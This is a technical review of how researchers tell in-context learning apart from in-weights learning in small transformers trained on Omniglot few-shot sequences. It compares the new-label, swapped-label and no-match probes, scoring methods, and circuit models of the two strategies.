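# Probes that separate in-context from in-weights solutions in few-shot transformer experiments

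## The few-shot task and the two ways to solve it

In-context learning is a trained neural network's ability to learn something new from its input alone. For example, a language model given three invented words and their meanings can correctly interpret a sentence that uses one of them, although the words never appeared in its training data. The network does not change in the process. Most of a network's abilities come instead from training, in which an algorithm compares the network's predictions with the right answers and adjusts the weights, the network's internal numbers, in small steps. A fact stored in the weights remains available whatever the input contains.

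In classification experiments, a network uses in-context learning (ICL) when it answers a question using the example-label pairs in the current sequence, without changing its weights. It uses in-weights learning (IWL) when it recalls a class-label association that it stored in its weights during training, regardless of what the sequence contains.

Large language models use both in-context learning (ICL) and in-weights learning, and the two are hard to separate because nobody knows exactly which facts the training text contained. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied the problem in a small network, using data they controlled completely. They wanted to explain why a model such as GPT-3 acquires ICL even though nobody trains it to. Their network was a transformer, the architecture behind today's language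 models, with about 830,000 weights. It took in a sequence of a few labelled handwritten characters and predicted the label of another.

Their design has an awkward property. The network can get the typical training question right by ICL, and it can get the same question right by IWL, so its training accuracy does not reveal which of the two it is using. To find out, researchers build probes: sets of test sequences on which different strategies give different answers. (Several papers call them evaluators. The word "probe" has another use in the field, for a linear classifier trained on a network's internal activations, which is a different tool.)

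### Omniglot and the older practice of reshuffling labels

The characters come from Omniglot, a dataset built to study how people and machines learn a new concept from a single example (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019, *The Omniglot challenge*). It contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 different people. Each character is a class, and each drawing is an exemplar of its class. Omniglot therefore has many classes with few exemplars of each, whereas most image datasets have few classes with many pictures of each. This makes it well suited to studying few-shot learning, in which a system must classify something after only a handful of examples.

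Before Chan and colleagues, work in meta-learning, or "learning to learn", had already trained networks on sequences of Omniglot characters, but with labels that changed during training. In *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016) divided training into episodes, each a short run of images and labels with its own classes. They reshuffled the labels between episodes to stop the network from slowly storing the pairings in its weights. Label 3, for example, could stand for one character in one episode and a different character in the next. When a class first appeared in an episode, the network could do little better than guess, but after that it could succeed by remembering the pairing it had just seen. On characters from outside the training set, it reached 82.8% accuracy on the second appearance of a class and 94.9% on the fifth.

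In *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) designed training to resemble the test. They switched the task continually during training because the network would later face tasks with unfamiliar classes. They also used the field's standard term, "N-way k-shot", for a problem in which the network gets k labelled examples of each of N classes and must decide which class a new item belongs to.

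When labels are reshuffled between sequences, memorized pairings are useless, so a network that succeeds must be using the context. In the documents used to train language models, a word keeps roughly the same meaning from one document to the next, yet these models still develop the ability to learn from context.

### Fixed labels and bursty sequences

Chan and colleagues gave each class one integer label and kept it fixed throughout training, as in ordinary supervised learning. Each training sequence has 17 elements. The first 16 form the context, which consists of eight images, each followed by its label. The last is the query, an image without a label, and the training loss depends only on the label the network predicts for it.

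The composition of the context makes ICL possible under fixed labels. Natural data is bursty, meaning that items come in clusters. A rare surname may be missing from thousands of documents and then occur thirty times in one. Chan and colleagues imitated this with bursty sequences, in which the context contains the query's class. In their version, the query's class and a second class, the distractor, each appear three times, and the remaining two pairs come from other classes.

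The distractor keeps the network from answering every bursty sequence correctly without using the query image. If the query's class appeared three times and five other classes once each, the network could do so by outputting the most frequent label in the context. With a distractor, two labels tie for most frequent, so this rule is right only half the time. To do better, the network has to use the query image.

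In the original experiments, the rest of the training data consisted of non-bursty sequences, whose images Chan and colleagues drew at random from all the classes. With 1,600 classes, the query's class appears among the eight context pairs in about one in 200 sequences, so the context almost never helps. When Chan and colleagues raised the share of bursty sequences, they measured more ICL and less IWL. Raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect.

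These patterns do not depend on handwriting. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced them with a two-layer network and with plain vectors in place of drawings. Each class k has a random centre μ_k, and an exemplar is that centre plus random noise η, rescaled to keep its length about constant:

x = (μ_k + εη) / √(1 + ε²)

The number ε sets how much members of a class differ from one another, the counterpart of 20 people's handwriting.

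Reddy also points out that if some training sequences are non-bursty, ICL alone cannot minimize the loss, because it fails on those sequences. A drift towards IWL is then simply what minimizing the loss requires. For this reason, the cleanest version of the experiment makes every sequence bursty, so that either strategy is enough, as Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) did in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*.

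| Training sequences | A class's label | Query's class in the context? | What solves the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-learning episodes | Changes between episodes | Yes | ICL only |
| Non-bursty | Fixed | Almost never | IWL only |
| Bursty | Fixed | Always | Either |

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) still uses the all-bursty design, with eight pairs and a query as before. The researchers also trained a separate set of models on data in which they reassigned the labels for every sequence. In this second condition, all four architectures came close to 100% accuracy within a million steps, which shows that they can learn to match when the task requires it. If one of them relies on stored labels in the all-bursty condition, it is probably not because it is unable to learn matching.

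Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) simplified the task further in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They used only two context pairs, one of which always shares the query's class. Each label therefore appears once, and the other pair serves as the distractor.

### One sequence, two routes to the right answer

Take a network for which, throughout training, character X has always had the label 23 and character Y the label 24. A and B are two other characters, with labels 7 and 310. The network receives this bursty sequence:

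Y 24, X 23, A 7, Y 24, X 23, B 310, X 23, Y 24, X ?

The network can use ICL to compare the query with the images in the context, find that it resembles the three drawings of X, and output the label that follows them, 23. It can also use IWL to recognize the query as an X and output the label it has stored for X, also 23. IWL would work just as well without the first sixteen elements. ICL requires some ability to generalize, since the query is usually a different person's drawing of X from the three in the context. IWL can work with less generalization, because each class has only 20 drawings, which recur throughout training. After the early stages, the network has normally seen the same query drawing before.

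Training loss cannot distinguish the two strategies. The loss on this sequence is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the label 23. A network that reaches p = 0.99 has a loss of 0.01 whether it uses matching, recall, or an average of the two in any proportion. Reddy notes that either strategy can reduce the loss to zero.

Testing on fresh data, the usual check for memorization, doesn't help here. Singh and colleagues estimated in 2023 that their recipe allows about 10^27 different training sequences, and their longest runs used 1.6 billion (50 million steps of 32 sequences), so sequences almost never repeat during training. A network could still answer every one from memory, because it needs only 1,600 associations between a class and a label, and new sequences made by the same recipe use the same associations.

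Chan and colleagues call a network's tendency to favor one type of learning a "bias" because neither type is inherently correct. The training data don't determine which one the network should use, but the network still tends to favor one.

### Making the strategies disagree

Every probe changes the sequence so that the two strategies give different answers, then checks which one the network gives. The weights stay frozen during testing, so the probe doesn't change what the network learned in training.

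Two changes to the example can show whether a network uses the context or relies on memory. The first is to pair X in the context with a number other than 23. Only a network that uses the context will output the new number. The second is to leave X out of the context, so that there is nothing to copy and a correct answer has to come from the weights. Chan and colleagues used the first change to measure ICL and the second to measure IWL.

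*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) applies the idea to quite different material. A small transformer learns to complete pairs of tokens, some common and some rare. One probe contains only rare tokens, so the network must find the answer in the context. A second contains only common tokens and omits the target pair from the context, so the network must rely on what its weights store about common pairs.

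A model could also combine ICL and IWL, a possibility the account above leaves out. Singh and colleagues warned in 2023 that the two are often hard to separate cleanly, because ICL can rely on stored information and apparent recall can use the labels in the context. The 2025 paper described a hybrid called context-constrained in-weights learning, which picks from the labels in the context the one that the weights associate with the query. This hybrid also answers 23 on the example above.

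### How a transformer matches and copies

Relabelling the context is a fair test of ICL only if a network that has learned to match can do so with pairings it has never seen. It probably can, because ICL in small transformers usually runs on a general matching circuit, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. The circuit consists of two attention heads, components that let one position in a sequence draw information from another. In the example, a "previous-token head" in an early layer copies the content of each image into the position of the label that follows it, so the position holding 23 also records that X came before it. An "induction head" in a later layer, working at the query, then attends to the position that carries a match for X and copies its label, 23, to the output. Olsson and colleagues write the rule as [A][B] … [A]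 → [B] and stress that it applies whatever A and B are, so it also works for a character from an unknown alphabet with an arbitrary label.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, observed this circuit forming in transformers trained on Omniglot with reshuffled labels. For a while, the networks picked one of the two labels in the context but were right only about 50% of the time. When the circuit formed, the loss dropped abruptly and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

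Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled attention heads in 12 large language models and found that few-shot accuracy depends mostly on function-vector heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task, rather than induction heads. Many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training. The match-and-copy circuit therefore explains ICL well in the small image-label networks, but probably explains only part of it in large language models.

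### Which strategy, and when

Chan and colleagues mainly asked which kinds of data lead to ICL, and they stopped training after 500,000 steps. In 2023, Singh and colleagues trained some networks a hundred times longer and found that ICL rose and later faded while the training loss kept falling. This shifted the focus from the data to how a network's strategy can change during training. Researchers can track such changes by applying a probe at intervals and plotting the results as a curve. The curve is meant to show whether the network is getting the answer from the context or from its weights at each point in training, which the loss doesn't reveal.

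## What each strategy predicts on each probe, and how answers are scored

A probe score is hard to interpret without knowing what a network following only one strategy would score. Simple arithmetic gives these ideal scores for a context with two example-label pairs, the length Singh and colleagues used in 2025.

### Four decision rules

Call the context pairs (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), and the query q. Let s(q, y) be the strength with which the weights associate the query's class with the label y. The label that training attached to the query's class is then the one with the highest s. Four rules cover most of what researchers have seen these networks do:

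- ICL: find the context image of the same class as q and output its label.
- IWL: output the label with the highest s(q, y) among all the labels in the training set.
- Context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL): output y₁ or y₂, whichever has the higher s(q, y).
- Guessing: output y₁ or y₂ at random.

CIWL uses the context only as a list of permitted answers, so its answer doesn't depend on which image is paired with which label. Singh and colleagues found that their networks were using this strategy at the end of training.

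Networks learn early to guess among the labels in the context. In the default version of Reddy's task, eight of the 32 possible labels appear in the context, so a network that has learned only that the answer is among them improves its accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Reddy tracked this with "context-label accuracy", the probability that the network outputs any label from the context, right or wrong, and found that it rose before the matching circuit formed. The 50% plateau in the 2024 experiments of Singh and colleagues was the same stage. Two of the five possible labels appeared in the context, so guessing between them gave 50% accuracy, compared with 20% for chance. The network tended to give the two labels equal probability rather than strongly favoring one at random.

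*Contrast Matters* (2026), a study of fine-tuning with examples in the context, has a separate score for copying context labels, alongside its in-weights and in-context probes. Under two of its three ways of choosing the context examples, the copying score fell during training as in-weights or in-context learning took over.

CIWL is closely related to guessing and to IWL. Suppose a network scores each label by

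score(y) = s(q, y) + b · [y is in the context],

where the bracket equals 1 if the label appears in the context and 0 otherwise. With b = 0, this is IWL. With a very large b, the network always outputs a context label and uses s to choose between them, which is CIWL. If b is large and s is the same for every label, the network guesses. The formula describes behaviour, and a trained network need not contain two separate parts that correspond to its two terms. In the 2025 networks, the same attention heads select the label and copy it.

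### Full and restricted scoring

For every query, a network trained on 1,600 classes produces 1,600 logits, which are raw scores, one per label, that are later converted into probabilities. Experimenters can get an answer from the logits in two ways. Full scoring takes the label with the highest logit. Restricted scoring compares only the labels shown in the context and takes the one with the higher logit.

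Suppose the context pairs X with 0 and Y with 1, the query is another X, and the label stored for X is 23. The network gives label 23 a logit of 5, label 0 a logit of 2 and label 1 a logit of 1. The same output is wrong under full scoring, where the answer is 23, and right under restricted scoring, where the answer is 0.

The chance level is 1/2 for restricted scoring with two labels. For full scoring, it is 1/1,600, or 1/12,800 when the experimenters enlarge Omniglot by rotating and flipping its characters.

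Chan and colleagues gave two reasons for using restricted scoring in their new-label probe. It keeps the chance level the same in every experiment, although the number of classes varies from 100 to 12,800. It also stops a network from beating chance merely by picking a label from the context. The second reason matters a good deal, because a network that only guesses between 0 and 1 is right half the time. That is the chance level under restricted scoring, but 800 times the chance level under full scoring with 1,600 classes.

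Restricted scoring cannot distinguish a network that uses pure IWL from one that uses CIWL. Ignoring every label outside the context is the same as giving the context labels an infinitely large b in the formula above, so the scoring itself imposes the constraint that defines CIWL.

Restricted scoring makes no sense for the no-match probe because it excludes the correct label, so Singh and colleagues (2025) used full scoring. At the end of their longest run, the network scored 0.08%, against a chance level of about 0.008%. Chance is so low here that a score ten times higher still means only about one correct answer in 1,250. Singh and colleagues allowed that the result might be noise.

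### The scores that follow

The table uses the characters from the earlier example, in which training paired X with 23, Y with 24, A with 7 and B with 310. The first three rows are for restricted scoring and the last is for full scoring.

| Probe | Context, then query | Counted as correct | ICL | IWL | CIWL | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New-label | X 0, Y 1, X ? | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
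| Swapped-label | X 24, Y 23, X ? | 24 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Label-present | A 23, B 310, X ? | 23 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No-match | A 7, B 310, X ? | 23 | about 0 | 1 | about 0 | 0 |

On the new-label probe, the weights map X to 23 and may also slightly favour 0 or 1. The experimenters assign 0 and 1 to the two classes at random for each sequence, so any fixed preference is right half the time. On the label-present probe, a matching circuit finds no second X, so it attends to whichever of A and B looks more like the query. The correct label is next to A or B at random, so the circuit is also right half the time. On the no-match probe, ICL and CIWL both wrongly produce 7 or 310. The entry includes "about" because a real network that finds no match may spread its output over many labels and occasionally produce 23 by luck.

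The new-label probe separates ICL from the other three rules but does not distinguish among those three. The swapped-label probe is the most informative of the four because it distinguishes every pair of rules except IWL and CIWL, which both return 23. The label-present probe identifies networks that use stored associations, but it does not show whether they need the label to be in the context. ICL and guessing get the same score on it. The no-match probe separates IWL from the other three rules.

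No row contains four different numbers, so no single probe can identify the strategy. The swapped-label and no-match probes can identify it together, because each rule produces a different pair of scores on them.

The original pair of probes, new-label and no-match, separates the strategies less well because CIWL and guessing get the same scores on them, 0.5 and about 0 respectively. A network that moves from ICL to CIWL would therefore look on these two probes as if it had started guessing. Training accuracy would distinguish the two, because CIWL gets every bursty training sequence right and guessing gets half of them right.

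Kapl and colleagues still relied on the original pair of probes in October 2026. They compared ordinary 12-layer transformers with "grown" ones, which start shallow and gain layers by duplication, and "looped" ones, which apply the same layers repeatedly. The grown and looped networks scored higher on the new-label probe and lower on the no-match probe, which the researchers presented as a difference in "solution preference". The lower no-match scores show less pure recall, but they don't show how much CIWL any of the networks used, because CIWL scores about zero on that probe however strong it is.

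Full scoring would let the new-label probe distinguish IWL from CIWL. A network that uses IWL would answer 23 and score 0, while one that uses CIWL would still answer 0 or 1 and score 0.5. The probe would still not separate CIWL from guessing, which also scores 0.5.

The table changes slightly for longer contexts. With eight pairs, the new-label and swapped-label probes still contain only two classes, with four examples of each, so guessing still scores 1/2. The label-present probe in the 2023 paper by Singh and colleagues uses a different class for every pair, so guessing among the eight labels scores 1/8.

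Mixtures of strategies are harder to identify than pure strategies. A swapped-label score of 0.5 fits both a network that guesses and one that uses ICL on half the sequences and CIWL on the other half. The new-label and label-present probes can distinguish the two, because the mixed network would score 0.75 on each and the guessing network would score 0.5. But this arithmetic assumes that the network uses only one strategy on each sequence, and real networks may well run both at once.

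### The networks trained on Zipf-distributed classes

One result in the 2022 paper shows how much can depend on scoring. Chan and colleagues made all classes equally common in most of their experiments, but in one set they used a Zipf distribution, in which the class of rank x appears with probability proportional to 1/x^α. The exponent α sets the skew, with all classes equally common at α = 0. At α = 1, with the 12,800 classes used here, the most common class accounts for about 10% of draws and the ten most common for about 29%, while thousands of others hardly ever appear.

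Of the Zipf exponents that Chan and colleagues tried, only α = 1 produced networks that did well on both original probes. These networks recalled the labels of the ten most common classes and passed the new-label probe on characters they had never seen. With less skew the networks showed little recall, and with more skew they lost ICL. The result attracted interest because word frequencies in natural languages also follow a Zipf distribution with an exponent of about 1.

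That finding used restricted scoring for the new-label probe. In an appendix, the researchers scored the same networks over all possible outputs, and the α = 1 networks did noticeably worse. To find out why, they measured how often each network output either of the two labels in the context, and the α = 1 networks did so less often. When restricted scoring limited them to those two labels, they usually chose the right one.

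The labels 0 and 1 had also appeared in training. In the Zipf experiments, they belonged to the two most common classes, so training had rewarded the networks for outputting them more often than any other label. The test characters had no stored label, so the networks presumably often answered with the label of a similar-looking character from training.

The α = 1 networks did have working ICL, since they stayed significantly above chance even under full scoring. Chan and colleagues concluded that a network can process a sequence both in context and in weights while it remains unsettled which result it will output. If so, the claim that in-context and in-weights learning coexist at exponent 1 is true of what the networks can do, but their top answers show less ICL than the headline score suggests.

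### Ability and preference

The Zipf case separates the network's ability to use the context when its weights supply no competing answer from its tendency to follow the context when they do supply one. A single accuracy figure can blur the two.

The new-label probe on held-out classes, with restricted scoring, comes close to measuring ability, because the weights hold no label for the query's class and scoring considers only the two labels in the context. The swapped-label probe measures preference, because both candidate labels are in the context, and the one paired with the query's class there differs from the one stored in the weights. A model can score near 0 on this probe and still have a working matching circuit.

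Scoring affects the preference measure too. Under full scoring, a swapped-label score of 0 could mean that the network always output the stored label, or that it output something else. A score of 0 implies recall only if the answer must be one of the two labels in the context.

Chan and colleagues use the word "bias" for what the new-label probe measures, which fits when the probe uses trained classes. Their main results use held-out classes, which have no label from training for the model to choose, so "ability" is the better word there.

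### A worked example with two added circuits

A simple model shows how preference can reverse while ability stays the same. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, studied a small task with only two labels, +1 and −1. The context contains 100 labelled items, the query is an exact copy of one of them, and the network has to give its label. They modelled the network as two circuits whose outputs add up:

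z = z_MLP + z_ATT

The first term comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a standard block of artificial neurons, which takes only the query as input and can memorize its label. The second comes from an attention head, which finds the query's copy in the context and retrieves the label there. The probability of the label +1 is σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), so the answer is +1 when z is positive and −1 when z is negative.

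The attention term is a weighted average of the context labels, multiplied by a learned strength w:

z_ATT = w · Σ aⱼℓⱼ

Here ℓⱼ is the label of item j, and the attention weight aⱼ grows with the item's similarity to the query. Once matching is sharp, nearly all the attention goes to the copy, so z_ATT is close to w times the copy's label.

In this hypothetical example, the strength of the attention term stays at 3, while the strength of the MLP term on trained items grows from 2 to 4 as the network memorizes more. In the table, a positive sign means the term pushes towards the label counted as correct.

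| Test | z_ATT | z_MLP, early → late | Sum, early → late | Score, early → late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sequence | 3 | 2 → 4 | 5 → 7 | 1 → 1 |
| Swapped label | 3 | −2 → −4 | 1 → −1 | 1 → 0 |
| Novel item | 3 | 0 → 0 | 3 → 3 | 1 → 1 |
| Trained item, no match | 3 or −3 | 2 → 4 | 5 or −1 → 7 or 1 | 0.5 → 1 |

When memory grows past a strength of 3 and the attention head stays the same, the score on the swapped-label test drops from 1 to 0, while the score on novel items stays at 1. Anyone who saw only the swapped-label curve might wrongly conclude that the network had lost ICL. Meanwhile, the loss on training sequences falls from about 0.0067 to 0.0009, so training seems to be going well.

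The drop is sudden here because every trained item has the same z_MLP. In a real network, z_MLP would pass 3 earlier for some items than for others, and the swapped-label score at any moment would be the share of items still below 3. A smooth decline in that score therefore does not imply that the context circuit is gradually weakening.

The last row shows the same masking in the other direction. When the context contains no copy of the query, a sharp attention head does not go quiet. It attends to whichever item happens to be most similar, and that item has the wrong label half the time. Early on, the MLP pushes towards the right answer with a strength of 2, but half the time the head overrules it with a strength of 3. The score is 0.5, the same as for a network that has memorized nothing. (With 100 items and only two labels, the correct label is practically always somewhere in the context,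 so this test is closer to the label-present probe than to the no-match probe in the image-label experiments.)

The row for novel items makes the simplifying assumption that z_MLP is 0 for items the network has never seen. Nguyen and Reddy point out that an MLP that has memorized its training set also gives novel items sizeable logits, whose sign is unrelated to the right answer. The novel-item score stays at 1 only while these logits remain below 3. If they reached 4, the network would get half of the novel items wrong and the score would fall to 0.5, again with no change in the attention head. The held-out version of the new-label probe is therefore a good but imperfect measure of ability.

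In Nguyen and Reddy's own account, ICL fades because the context circuit really does weaken. Their training includes regularization, a penalty on large weights. Once memory explains most of the training data, a large w earns little reduction in loss and still incurs the penalty, so it shrinks. The value it settles at satisfies

w · e^w = c / λ

where λ is the size of the penalty and c measures how much the MLP has yet to memorize. As c falls, so does w. Even this decline could escape an accuracy curve for a while. If w fell from 3 to 1 and the stray logits stayed below 1, accuracy on novel items would remain at 1, although the probability of the right label would drop from 95% to 73%.

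All of this depends on an assumption, which Nguyen and Reddy state openly: the two circuits work independently and their logits simply add. They did not derive the model from the transformer. They did test it, partly through a relation between the two kinds of probe. If w is large and memory still weak, the loss on novel items should be about e^(−w), because the head is right with strength w. The loss on trained items without a match should be about w/2, because the head is wrong half the time with strength w. Combining the two gives

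no-match loss ≈ −½ · log(novel-item loss)

For instance, a novel-item loss of 0.01 should go with a no-match loss of about 2.3. In their one-layer transformer, the measured losses closely followed this curve and its counterpart for the period after ICL has faded, which is good evidence for independence in that network. Independence may not hold in other networks, since Singh and colleagues found in 2025 that ICL and CIWL shared components in their two-layer networks.

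### Choosing between predictors instead of adding them

The circuits need not add. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, proposed a model in which a gate chooses between them. (The first author is Bryan Chan; Stephanie Chan led the 2022 experiments.) For each input, the output is

f = α · g + (1 − α) · h

where g is a predictor that sees only the query, h is one that averages the labels in the context by similarity, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that can differ from one input to the next. Here the line between ability and preference is part of the design: g and h are what the model can do, and α decides which of them it uses.

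In the ideal version, α equals 1 whenever g's expected error is no higher than h's, and 0 otherwise. g's error on an item shrinks as training includes more examples of it. h's error has a floor if the context contains irrelevant labels, because similarity weighting never excludes them completely. With two possible labels, eight context pairs and the paper's settings, the bound puts this floor at about 0.02. If an item's label is nearly certain, g's error eventually falls below the floor, and the gate switches to memory for that item. On rare or novel items, the gate keeps using the context.

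This would lower swapped-label scores but not novel-item scores, as in the additive example. The theory does not explain why ICL fades when every training sequence is bursty and either strategy could in principle do equally well, and Chan and colleagues leave that case open.

Label probabilities might distinguish a gate from a sum, which accuracy alone could not do. If the circuits add, the probability of the context label for a trained item on the swapped-label probe falls gradually through 50%. In the worked example, it falls from 73% to 27%. If an all-or-nothing gate selects one circuit, the answer for the same item should switch abruptly from a confident one based on the context to a confident one based on memory.

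## Few-shot tests with new labels, on held-out and on trained classes

The new-label probe is the standard test for ICL in image-label experiments. It has two versions, one with test characters that were absent from training and one with characters that had different labels in training. Papers tend to report the result of either version as ICL accuracy, and some don't state explicitly which one they used.

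### Building a test sequence

Chan and colleagues built each test sequence in five steps:

1. Choose two classes at random from the test pool.
2. Take four drawings of each.
3. Give one class the label 0 and the other the label 1, at random.
4. Shuffle the eight image-label pairs to form the context.
5. Choose one of the two classes at random and add a drawing of it, without a label, as the query.

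With two held-out characters P and Q, a sequence might look like this:

P 0, Q 1, Q 1, P 0, Q 1, P 0, P 0, Q 1, Q ?

The right answer here is 1, but it could be 0 in another sequence with the same two characters. The score counts only the outputs for 0 and 1, so chance is one half.

Each label appears four times, so a network cannot output the most frequent one, and a network that always copies the last label in the context is right only half the time.

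The held-out pool can be small. Omniglot has 1,623 characters, so training on 1,600 of them leaves at most 23 for the test, which make 253 pairs. With 20 drawings of each character, there are still more than enough possible test sequences, but the score depends on how easy those few characters are to tell apart.

### Which classes each paper uses

Chan and colleagues used held-out classes for their main results and trained classes for a comparison in an appendix. The later papers by Singh and colleagues apparently use trained classes, although neither says so directly. In 2023, Singh and colleagues explained that training had not associated the test labels with the test images, which would be an odd thing to say about images the network had never seen. In their example, characters X and Y are labeled 23 and 24 in training and 0 and 1 in the test. In 2025, Singh and colleagues described their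 test as replacing the training labels with 0 and 1.

*Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture that processes the context and the query separately. It describes its ICL test in almost the same words as the 2023 paper, so the test probably uses trained classes too.

| Paper | Test classes | Pairs in context |
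|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, 2022, main results | Held-out | 8 |
| Chan and colleagues, 2022, appendix | Trained | 8 |
| Singh and colleagues, 2023 | Trained (implied) | 8 |
| Singh and colleagues, 2025 | Trained (implied) | 2 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Trained (implied) | 8 |
| Kapl and colleagues, 2026 | Held-out | 8 |

A held-out test would need some care in the 2025 setup. Singh and colleagues enlarged Omniglot to 12,984 classes by rotating and flipping the characters, then trained on a random 12,800 of them, so nearly all of the remaining 184 classes must be rotated or flipped versions of training characters. Chan and colleagues enlarged the dataset in the same way but kept all versions of trained characters out of the held-out set.

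### What the held-out test found in 2022

Chan and colleagues varied one property of the training data at a time and measured how the score on held-out classes changed. The effects described earlier for burstiness and the number of classes come from this test.

The gain from extra classes continued beyond 1,600. With 90% of sequences bursty, networks trained on 12,800 classes did better still.

Chan and colleagues compared networks after the same number of exposures per class, and the one with 1,600 classes was still much slower to memorize. A network with more classes sees each of them less often, but that alone doesn't fully explain why it memorizes less.

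The researchers noted a complication in their result for 12,800 classes. They counted each of a character's eight rotated and flipped versions as a separate class with its own label. Some characters look the same after a half-turn or in a mirror, so practically identical images could have different labels in different sequences. In a separate experiment, Chan and colleagues gave every class several labels and chose one at random for each sequence, keeping it constant within that sequence. This raised the held-out score, because only the context shows which label applies. If a class has two equally likely labels, a network that relies on memory alone is right at most half the time, and its average loss cannot fall below log 2, or about 0.69. Part of the gain from 1,600 to 12,800 classes may therefore come from symmetrical characters.

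The researchers also varied how much the members of a class differ from one another. In the simplest condition, each class was a single unchanging image. In intermediate conditions, they added new random noise to that image each time it appeared. In the most varied condition, they used all 20 drawings. More variation led to more ICL. This surprised them because variation makes both matching and memorization harder, but evidently it hampers memorization more.

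This effect has a limit. Singh and colleagues found in 2023 that going from 10 to 15 to 20 drawings per class raised the highest ICL score during training. They then compared two datasets of 256,000 images each, one with 12,800 classes of 20 images and the other with 1,600 classes of 160. The dataset with more classes produced the higher peak, and 160 images per class did worse even than the usual 20. If the extra images were rotated and flipped drawings, as seems likely from the numbers, a network would often have had to match an upright character to a sideways one.

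Chan and colleagues also tried recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry a running summary forward. They tested two kinds, each with 2 and with 12 layers, using 15 combinations of training settings for each version. None scored above chance on held-out characters, whereas transformers trained on the same data did. The recurrent networks were no better than the transformers at recall, so a stronger reliance on memory doesn't explain their failure.

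### What the similar scores on trained classes mean

Chan and colleagues repeated these transformer tests with trained characters, again labelled 0 and 1. The pattern was very similar in every case, though scores were slightly higher than on held-out characters.

They used this to respond to the suspicion that apparent ICL in large language models only draws on examples from training. Their networks matched unfamiliar characters almost as well as familiar ones, so ICL on new material is at least possible without special training for it. The result doesn't show how much of a language model's few-shot performance comes from this kind of ICL.

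Networks trained on few classes, or on data with little burstiness, did poorly on the held-out test, most likely because they had little ability to match a query to the examples in context. If they could match but couldn't represent unfamiliar characters well, they should have done much better on trained characters, and they didn't. If they had a working matching circuit that memorized labels overrode, their held-out scores should have stayed high, because they had no memorized labels for held-out characters.

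Held-out characters have no memorized label, and restricted scoring leaves a trained character's memorized label out of the comparison. The similar scores therefore do not show that the context outweighed memorized labels in the networks' predictions.

In the earlier scoring example, the memorized label 23 had a logit of 5, but restricted scoring compared only labels 0 and 1 and accepted the answer 0. If further training raised only the logit for 23, from 5 to 20, the restricted score would not change.

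Memory can affect the restricted score only by favouring label 0 over label 1 or the reverse. It is unlikely to favour either by much, because neither label was ever correct for X in training and the loss pushed both down. Memory and context therefore conflict only partly on this probe. In a network that adds the two, the score hardly changes as memory gets stronger.

This changes if memory suppresses the context's contribution instead of outweighing it. In the gated model that Bryan Chan's group proposed in 2024, the network can switch to memory for familiar inputs and ignore the context. The labels 0 and 1 would then get roughly equal logits on trained characters, and the score would drop to about one half, while the score on held-out characters stayed high. Such a large gap between the two scores would be good evidence that a network turns off matching for classes it was trained on.

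Chan and colleagues found no such gap, but their training was short. In the networks with the most ICL, recall was still weak after 500,000 steps, so there was little memory to interfere. The close agreement may not hold over much longer runs like those of Singh and colleagues in 2023.

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence about why a network might score near chance on trained characters. They recorded the network's final-layer representation of the query, once when the context labelled the query's class 0 and once when it labelled it 1. In a network with strong recall and almost no ICL, the two sets of representations overlapped, so the context label hardly affected how the network represented the query. In a network with some ICL, the two sets separated. Across three training settings and four points in training, a wider separation went with a higher ICL score. The first network's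 failure therefore seems to reflect a lack of ICL rather than ICL that recall narrowly outweighed.

### New characters with old labels

The held-out test uses new classes but labels them 0 and 1, which each belonged to some other character in training. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and argue that it makes the test harder, if anything, since the network has to overcome what it learned about those labels.

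The old labels cannot inflate the score through memory, because the test assigns them at random. In 2023, Singh and colleagues also tried other pairs of labels, such as 15 and 20, and found little difference.

The test doesn't show whether a network could copy a label it had never seen, though in this setup it almost certainly could not. The network has one vector for a label in the context and a separate output for giving that label as the answer. It has to learn which vector goes with which output during training, so it can't learn the match for a label that training never included. Chan and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to use the same vectors for input and output, so that copying the input vector would be enough to select the right answer. The other is to build new labels out of familiar pieces, much as language models build rare words.

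A high score on held-out characters therefore shows that the network can pair unfamiliar images with familiar labels, which is a narrower ability than learning any new category with any new name.

### Testing matching and copying separately

A network can fail the new-label probe because the matching or the copying went wrong, and you can't tell which from the score. Singh and colleagues tested matching and copying separately in their 2024 study of induction heads.

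They used 50 characters with one drawing each and five labels, and assigned the labels afresh for every sequence. A context had two image-label pairs. There are 20 ways to put two different labels in the two positions, and the researchers used 16 of them in training. The full training set was therefore

50 × 49 × 2 × 16 = 78,400

sequences: 50 × 49 ordered choices of two characters, two choices of query and 16 arrangements of labels.

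The unseen-class test used 100 characters from outside the training set to check whether matching works on new images. The relabelling test used familiar characters with label combinations left out of training, to check whether copying works in general. A network that had learned separate rules for particular pairs of labels would pass the first test and fail the second. The trained network did well on both, so it had evidently learned a general procedure.

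The copying step is worth checking because it can delay learning. Singh and colleagues found that copying was one of three components that had to develop before the network could solve the task. Earlier work had mostly treated copying as the easy part and focused on matching.

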